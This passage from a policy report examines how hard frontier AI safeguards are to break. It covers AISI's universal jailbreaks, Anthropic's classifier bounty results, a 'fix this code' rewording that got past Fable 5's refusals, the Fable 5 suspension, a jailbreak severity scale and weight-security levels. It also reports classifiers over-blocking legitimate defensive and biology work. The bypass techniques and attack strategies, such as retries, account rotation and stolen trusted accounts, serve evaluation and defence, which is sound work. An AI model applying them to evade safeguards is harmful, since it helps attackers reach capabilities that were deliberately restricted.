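- how often criminals take over the accounts of approved customers;
- whether banned users can buy access through front companies or other middlemen;
- how well the company protects the weights from thieves and from its own staff.

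The inspector would need these figures separately for amateurs, professional criminals and states. Some of the figures may not exist yet, even inside the companies. They also go out of date when a company changes its classifiers or admits a new group of customers.

Few outsiders can insist on any of this. When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2025, independent testers such as METR and AISI mostly worked with safeguarded versions, possibly because the companies gave them nothing else. Bowen and colleagues want the law to guarantee government safety agencies access to models without safeguards. They cite Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the authorities evaluate general-purpose models through a software interface or other technical means, and see the source code when necessary. The European Commission has been able to evaluate such models since August 2, 2026, according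 to The Next Web's "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (August 2026). But it is not clear that the right to inspect a model includes the right to make the company build a helpful-only version. The EU's code of practice provides for access to the least safeguarded version, but only at companies that choose to sign it.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that no existing body could enforce their thresholds, because a law like SB 53 only holds each developer to its own framework. They argue that an outside tester can already run a model on a practice network, but only an organisation with the power to demand records could check a claim about exposure. They think that power might come from the EU code or a successor to SB 53.

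Inspection also creates a security risk. A helpful-only version made for testers is another dangerous copy that somebody could steal, and sending it to a government agency means it must be guarded there too. Bowen and colleagues accept this risk and propose strict security and confidentiality rules. An inspector could reduce the risk further by testing the model on the company's own computers, though the company would then control the test conditions.

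## How hard the safeguards are to break

Anyone who scores the deployed product needs to know how often its safeguards fail when people try to break them. Testers eventually find jailbreaks in almost every model, so counting them is not enough. A jailbreak is more serious if attackers can find it quickly, if it unblocks many harmful tasks, and if it leaves the model as capable as before.

A jailbreak's breadth matters because safeguards work mainly by slowing attackers down, as in the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues. An attacker with a narrow jailbreak has to spend more time on every new task, but one who has found a universal jailbreak can work at close to full speed from then on.

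### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic uses a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what its models may help with. Claude should help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly. Anthropic generates artificial examples from these rules and trains the classifiers on them to recognize which exchanges to block.

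The first version of the classifiers, from 2025, was effective but expensive to run. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses, found one universal jailbreak.

The 2025 classifiers examined requests and answers separately, so an answer could look harmless without the question. The 2026 version examines them together. In tests with human attackers, this change cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but needed 50% more computing power. To reduce the computation, Anthropic then added the kind of first-stage probe that Fable 5's cyber safeguards also use. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because the probe doesn't refuse anything itself.

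| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38% increase | 0.05% of requests |
| Universal jailbreaks found in testing | One | None |

In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability in the new system. Anthropic reports this as a rate of 0.005 per thousand queries, or one in 198,000. A method that has worked once may keep working until the company fixes the weakness, so this rate is not the next attacker's chance of success.

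Some jailbreaks also made the model much less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to as low as 32%. A novice who got past the classifiers might therefore receive bad advice and not recognise it. But the loss varied between jailbreaks, and Anthropic thinks attackers can probably develop ones that preserve more of the model's ability.

One company's clean record may not last either. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems".

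### What AISI's testers got through

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes universal jailbreaks for every system AISI has tested. The answers AISI obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so jailbreaking does not always cause the large losses in accuracy that Anthropic measured.

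The time AISI needs to break safeguards has grown, at least for biology. It compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

This progress has been uneven across subjects. Xander Davies of AISI said that breaking safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, according to the summary of Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*. Safeguards also don't improve automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts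 into them.

In the spring of 2026, AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5. In six hours, its researchers developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final version was stronger because the version it received had a configuration fault.

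GPT-5.6's safeguards did no better against AISI, although OpenAI had tested them more intensively than those of any earlier release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) confirms that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the July launch. AISI often needed only hours to find them, and some worked on long tasks such as developing exploits. The jailbreaks also did not appear to weaken the model's performance on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

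OpenAI had also spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching for universal jailbreaks automatically. It measured the best one on CyberGym, a test in which a model has to reproduce known software flaws:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on, before the fix | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on, after the fix | 0% |

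The jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance, so stopping it depended almost entirely on the system of classifiers around the model. The fix worked completely against this attack, but AISI's results show why that is weak evidence about the next one.

AISI's testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI showed them the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of its safety monitor and the classifiers' decisions in real time. Anthropic has also given government testers direct access to classifier scores, which let them refine their attacks. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer to break the safeguards. But a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service can keep trying for months, and one successful attack may be enough if the members share the method.

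### A thousand hours on Fable 5's safeguards

Fable 5's cyber safeguards have the best published record. Anthropic tested them before the June launch with outside companies, a bug bounty and an automated attacker. Much of this work, including the roughly 1,000 hours participants spent on the public bounty, used Claude Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Successful attacks |
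|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an older jailbreak | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| Automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Single answers, and sometimes several steps of an attack |

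Nobody listed in the table had found a universal jailbreak for complete cyberattacks by launch. AISI came closest. Within hours, its testers got the model to answer individual questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes make it carry out several malicious steps in a row but could not reliably get it through a long task. AISI was still modifying its attack when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned that these hours cannot be compared with those for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 because it spent much of the time adapting its methods.

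The bounty is weaker evidence than its size suggests. A hundred thousand attempts in 1,000 hours averages 36 seconds each, which leaves little time for the long attacks that matter most. Participants also could not connect their own programs to the model to automate their attacks, or go back a step after a block. The automated attacker, which could go back a step, completed 57% of its tasks against Opus 4.8 with that model's ordinary safeguards and 5% against Fable 5, a large improvement under harder conditions than the bounty's.

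These tests also give little evidence of how much of Fable 5's ability would survive a jailbreak. Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would be evidence of working safeguards rather than a lack of skill. That was a sensible way to test blocking, but completing such a task would show only that Fable 5 could be made to do what older models could already do, and the danger lies in the abilities those models lack.

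Part of the improvement comes from blocking more. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop exploit development and penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic also blocks a large share of lower-risk security work as a safety margin, and it made this margin wider than on earlier models. Like the wide biology margin at launch, this catches more disguised attacks but also blocks more legitimate work.

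An outside count supports the same conclusion. 0DIN, a company that runs bug bounties, tried jailbreaks it already knew about and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). The 11 is a minimum, because 0DIN had to stop early when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 over a jailbreak that had drawn regulators' attention. Such counts give trivial and dangerous jailbreaks equal weight, which is one reason Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale.

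Anthropic reported similar results for Fable 5.1. The automated attacker completed 4.5% of its tasks, and Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours without getting a complete working exploit from the model. However, Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted partners, before release.

### One hundred attempts

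Suppose that safeguards block 99% of attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others, like a separate roll of a die. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To bring this down to 1%, the company would have to block 99.99% of attempts. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, just over 99%, and the model did nothing to disguise what it was doing.

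None of the 2,000 submissions to Fable 5's private bounty succeeded, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.15%. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 78% chance of producing at least one success. OpenAI accounts for repetition in one of its jailbreak tests, where the model passes a round of *n* attacks only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

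But real attempts are not independent. If a classifier blocks a method once, it will probably block it again, so repeating it gains the attacker little. If the classifier misses a method, the attacker can keep using it. A 99% blocking rate could mean that every method works once in 100 tries, or that 99 methods never work and one always does. The second case is much worse once somebody has found the method that works.

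Account bans limit how many attempts an attacker can make. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the company closes an account after five blocked attempts. One account gives the attacker about a 5% chance of success, and making 100 attempts takes 20 accounts. If the company can link those accounts through payment details or shared behaviour, the attacker may never reach 100 attempts.

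Monitoring can also make later attempts harder. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests, and the monitors look at more of the user's activity at once. Staff who notice a new jailbreak can block it for all users. These measures bring the true risk below 63%, but attackers raise it again when they learn from each block or buy a working jailbreak.

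The number of steps in an attack matters too. OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that if each one needs a separate jailbreak, the effort required grows exponentially with the number of exchanges. Suppose that 90% of steps get through and that a task has 50 steps. If the attacker must start over after any block, finishing takes about 1,900 requests on average. If the attacker can retry the blocked step, it takes about 56.

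OpenAI's argument is therefore strong only if a block makes the attacker lose the work done so far. A ban can do that, at least if it also cuts off access to the earlier conversation. But the argument does not hold for a universal jailbreak that keeps working throughout a long task, and AISI found such jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

An attacker may also avoid the safeguards by taking over a trusted customer's account. On tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI lists stolen trusted accounts as a threat and requires individual members of the programme to use stronger account security. Even these accounts do not unlock everything, as Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of requests on a separate test of more advanced cyber requests.

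### Misuse by real customers

The clearest documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. The company detected the campaign in September and banned the accounts over the following days.

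The attackers faced nothing like Fable 5's safeguards. Even Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had no classifiers that blocked cyber requests. The case is therefore poor evidence about today's classifiers, but it shows that capable groups will use a commercial product for attacks if they can. It also shows the limits of monitoring, since Anthropic stopped the campaign only after some break-ins had succeeded.

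The public evidence on weapons is about dangerous answers, not attacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons after a model upgrade in the summer of 2025, and that biology experts judged some of the replies "dangerously accurate". Most poisons are not weapons of mass destruction, and a question about one may come from a novelist or a worried parent, but an accurate reply could still help someone commit murder.

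After a researcher published an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic checked recent traffic and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. Anthropic also said that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information that was already public. This is mildly reassuring, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only a short time, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it recognised.

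### Safeguards against biological weapons

The newest models resist known attacks on their biology safeguards much better than their predecessors did. OpenAI tested refusal training alone, with the classifiers off, on two sets of jailbreak prompts about biology. GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of one set and 98.2% of the other, compared with 5.8% and 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison exaggerates the progress because OpenAI's automated attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Still, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so the improvement was not only a result of training against the same attacker.

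With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not refuse the other 17%, but SecureBio has pointed out that answers to such requests vary a lot in how risky they are. Astra also blocked about 5% of harmless requests, up from 1% for its predecessor.

Other tests are less encouraging. Constantin reports that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. That could mean anything from history to laboratory instructions, so how much it matters depends on what they obtained. In Anthropic's simulated conversations about biological weapons, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 73% of the time through the API, down from 94% for Fable 5, and 89% of the time in Anthropic's own app, down from 92%. These results don't show whether anyone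 could build a weapon from the model's answers, but they do show that a newer model's safeguards are not always better.

Two features of biology help the defender. Few ordinary customers need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so a company can block a wide area without losing much business, although this can seriously harm those who do need the help. Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to Constantin. Biological work is also slow. OpenAI expects a would-be attacker to need repeated, specific help with failed experiments, which gives the company many chances to notice and close the account. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases.

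In the hands of novices, a product with strong biology safeguards is probably much less dangerous than the same model without safeguards, and it is reasonable to give it a better score. The case for a better score is much weaker for expert teams and states. AISI's specialists needed only hours to break some of the best-defended systems of 2025, and a well-funded weapons programme could hire people with similar skills. Anthropic also thinks Mythos 5 could significantly help expert teams and states. To get credit for its safeguards against them, a company would need to show that a team with such skills had tried for a long time to break the safeguards and failed.

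### Safeguards against cyberattacks

Cyber safeguards have to allow far more, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, and whether a request is harmful often depends on who is asking and why. Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and promises to respond quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. Several days of work is a real obstacle for a casual criminal, but someone who found a universal jailbreak in private might need it only briefly, since Astra's browser attack took little more than a day.

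Given AISI's results, GPT-5.6 would not earn a better cyber score for its safeguards if the test were a skilled team with inside information. Fable 5 did better in the time AISI had. OpenAI's results for Astra are also better than those for GPT-5.6:

- Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak prompts without help from the classifiers, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Jailbreaks reported against earlier models no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench.
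- Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require it to unblock forbidden tasks while preserving the model's ability.

But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. The company says it has added fixes and is testing them against new attacks. The result is less alarming because the searchers could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, but it also shows that the private companies had missed some jailbreaks. OpenAI reported no jailbreak testing of Astra by AISI, whose testers had broken the previous model's safeguards every time and would have provided the most useful comparison.

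An ordinary customer who asks Fable 5 or Astra to attack a company will almost certainly fail, so the product's score is the right one for that customer. But the published tests lasted hours or days, and skilled attackers can take much longer. Until an independent team has spent weeks trying to get a complete attack out of these products and failed, the score without safeguards is the safer guide to what a determined group could do with them.

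## The US suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government restricted it so tightly over a jailbreak that the company shut it down for everyone. The restrictions lasted 18 days. The jailbreak was narrow, and no tester had found a universal one. Officials seem to have acted mainly on what the model could do without its safeguards, since nobody had shown them a customer carrying out an attack with the product.

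### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners on June 9, 2026. That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading companies' models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

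The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

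The directive relied on export controls, which governments normally use to stop sensitive goods and technology from going abroad. Anthropic needed permission to give either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it. Under the "deemed export" standard, sharing a technology with a foreigner on US soil counts as exporting it. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, and the order also covered its own foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone.

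Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that the government's real goal was to block everyone, including Americans. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought the directive was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress never designed these powers for AI systems that the public uses through a company's servers.

### Three words

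Most of what outsiders know about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Moussouris explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

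Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to find weaknesses. Moussouris accepted that the trick was easy but denied that it was a jailbreak. Defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and in her view the model had worked as intended.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. That code may be one of the test scripts Moussouris mentions, since a script that checks a patch often has to trigger the flaw. Anthropic then tested weaker models on the same problems. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

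These results make it unlikely that Amazon's researchers had obtained anything an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about what others could do with the technique. Known and planted flaws are a poor test of whether "fix this code" would also lead Fable 5 to flaws that only a model of its strength can find. Testing that would require using the technique on code whose flaws the weaker models miss. Anthropic said the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but its account doesn't describe such a test.

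### The government's reasons

Officials treated Mythos as a special case. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos set, and that any model at or above that level would need to go through the administration first. Officials also reasoned that if American researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

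They also objected to how Anthropic had responded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), another official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had warned at launch that it probably could not make any model immune to jailbreaks. But it says the government explicitly approved the release, and a source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve the problem.

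Some of the government's worries had nothing to do with Fable 5's safeguards. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Officials had also objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of Chinese ties. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

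The government was reasonably concerned about a very capable model whose new safeguards had shown a gap within two days. Nobody could be sure on June 12 how far the gap extended. But the evidence officials are known to have had on the jailbreak was thin, and the administration's earlier quarrel with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract made its motives harder to judge. A White House official said the two disputes were unrelated. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that some models might need export restrictions but questioned whether security had driven this decision.

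### Would the standard halt every release?

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that withdrawing a product over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it became the industry standard. The company did not expect any developer to achieve perfect jailbreak resistance. It planned to keep easily found jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very hard to find, and use monitoring to shut down successful attacks quickly. It also supported letting the government block unsafe releases, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

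Anthropic is right about a standard that covers every model. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks, which are much more serious than Amazon's technique, in every system it had tested. But officials seem to have treated a jailbreak as grounds for withdrawal only if the model is at Mythos level or above. In June this narrower standard affected only one company, though it would have covered more as other models caught up. According to CEPA, a policy research organisation, OpenAI soon limited the release of its most advanced model, citing similar concerns from the White House.

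Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. By June 16, nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking them away from defenders was dangerous while rivals were advancing.

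The signatories were probably right about Amazon's technique, although Moussouris acknowledged that colleagues who signed had not read the report. Their broader claim about Mythos-class models is doubtful. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If that was true in June, the government had good reason to worry about the model without its safeguards, even if Amazon's finding revealed very little of that ability.

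### The return, and what the fix cost

The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of American organisations on June 26. It lifted the export controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

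By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The company says that in the rest, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong, which suggests that the government's testers did not think the original safeguards had failed badly.

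The 99% figure applies only to this one technique, and it measures how often Fable 5 withholds its own answer. The user may still get an answer, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same flaws. For the flaws in Amazon's report, the fix may therefore have done more to change which model answers than to limit what a determined user can learn.

Anthropic says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but it gave no rate. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would make the model less useful for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that this had happened, and that most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos. No one disputes that defenders lost something, but outsiders can't tell how much without a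 false-alarm rate.

### The safety margin

Anthropic said it considered the jailbreak minor because Fable 5 has a wide safety margin, meaning that its classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless. A disguised attack has to look very innocent to get through, and a jailbreak may unlock some of the requests in this margin without unlocking anything dangerous.

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

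| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
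| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained fits the last two rows, which supports Anthropic's view. The code demonstrating an exploit is harder to place there, because exploit development is in the second row and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic nevertheless described the reported behaviour as routine defensive work. The demonstration did little harm if Haiku 4.5 could have written it too, but by Anthropic's own categories the researchers got slightly past the margin.

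### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic also published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale is meant to give companies and governments a common way to judge how urgent a finding is. A tester scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models. The top score of 4 requires expert-level results, or a large acceleration of experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses them.
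- **Breadth:** how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little work and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

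The tester adds the scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the jailbreak.

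A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0 without being scored on the other axes. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have scored well above zero. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, even though the model had done the same thing.

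If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's technique is also CJS-0. The request is three words long and now public, so it would score high on discoverability, but discoverability no longer counts. This makes sense if the technique gives attackers nothing new, since an easier way to get what they already have adds no danger.

But the rule makes the whole score depend on the choice of comparison. A tester who tries a jailbreak only on easy flaws will find that other models can match it and stop testing. The score of zero for Amazon's technique is well supported for the flaws in the report but less certain for harder ones. Anthropic also has an interest in a scale that clears the finding that forced it to withdraw its product. An independent tester should therefore choose the problems and the comparison models, and include some problems that the weaker models can't solve.

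### Fable 5 under the three scoring rules

Amazon's report would have been irrelevant to a regulator who scored only the model without safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so they would have received the same score on June 9, June 12 and July 1. Mythos Preview had probably crossed the cyberattack line in April, at least against weak targets, so the stronger Mythos 5 had very likely crossed it before launch. Under a strict version of this rule, Anthropic could not have released Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even with a new classifier.

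Scored as a deployed product, Fable 5 probably never crossed the cyberattack red line. Amazon's researchers got help with flaws that Opus 4.8 could also find, and nobody had shown that a customer could get the product to carry out an autonomous attack. A regulator applying this rule would still have wanted more tests after the report, particularly on harder code. Mythos 5 would have needed a separate assessment because its partners used it with the cyber safeguards lifted.

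If the regulator scored capability together with release conditions, the two versions could get different verdicts. Fable 5 gave the public access to a very capable model, so its verdict would depend on how much its classifiers let through. Mythos 5 let its users do far more, but only vetted partners could use it. Amazon's technique was irrelevant to those partners, who already had the abilities that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. But suspected Chinese access to Mythos would have counted heavily against it.

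The Commerce Department put the same restriction on both versions, which fits the first rule best. But it imposed that restriction in response to a jailbreak and lifted it after Anthropic improved the safeguards, which makes sense only if safeguards count. The order in which access returned fits the third rule, because selected American organisations regained the less protected version before the public regained the more protected one. Officials never published a rule, so negotiation may explain these decisions as much as principle does.

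### Should one narrow jailbreak count as a crossing?

Amazon's finding should not count as crossing the Beijing cyberattack line. The line forbids systems that can carry out damaging attacks autonomously, but the researchers supplied the code and did several steps by hand. Finding a flaw in that code also falls far short of breaking into a company and causing serious losses.

If every narrow jailbreak counted, any model with a dangerous ability would cross the red line as soon as somebody got past one safeguard, whatever they obtained. Scoring the deployed product would then give almost the same result as scoring the model without safeguards, only later.

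A narrow jailbreak can still be serious. One that worked only for attacks on one type of industrial controller could cause enormous damage if it let the model carry out the whole attack. For the weapons line, a narrow jailbreak might give a capable team the one step it was missing. Whether the product has crossed a red line therefore depends more on what a jailbreak unblocks than on how many attacks it makes possible.

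A narrow jailbreak of a model this capable is a good reason to retest it quickly, and perhaps to restrict access for a few days if nobody knows how far the technique extends. The restriction should cover only the version whose safeguards are in doubt. In June, defenders using Mythos 5 also lost access, although the fault in Fable 5's classifiers created no new way to misuse Mythos.

Testing before release helps but may miss a simple trick. Anthropic says the US government was among those who tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, yet the "fix this code" trick became known only after launch. The company has since promised designated government partners more early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its technical staff working alongside the testers.

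## The unsafeguarded copy inside the company

A classifier that blocks a customer's request leaves the model's weights unchanged. Anthropic can make Fable 5 useless to a weapon-maker who buys a subscription, but its servers still hold weights that could help that person. Relying on a good score for the product therefore means assuming that outsiders can't steal the weights and that the staff, testers and partners who use less protected versions won't cause harm with them.

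### Five levels of security

Weights attract thieves because they cost a lot to make and little to use. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computers and the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. The thief can then use the model without anyone monitoring the requests or a classifier blocking them.

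RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to get at weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. It then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Skilled hackers looking for easy targets |
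| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level attackers | Intelligence agencies, including those that can mount over 100 such operations a year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A state that makes one company's weights a main target |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At level 3, a company gives far fewer people access to the weights, and only through software that makes copying difficult. At level 4, it isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. Level 5 is still new in practice, and the first revision of a detailed standard for it, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in May 2026.

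Selling access makes the higher security levels harder to reach. A company could lock an unreleased model in an isolated data centre, but it has to keep a product online for its customers. Putting a well-safeguarded product on the market can therefore make the weights behind it easier to attack.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have in place

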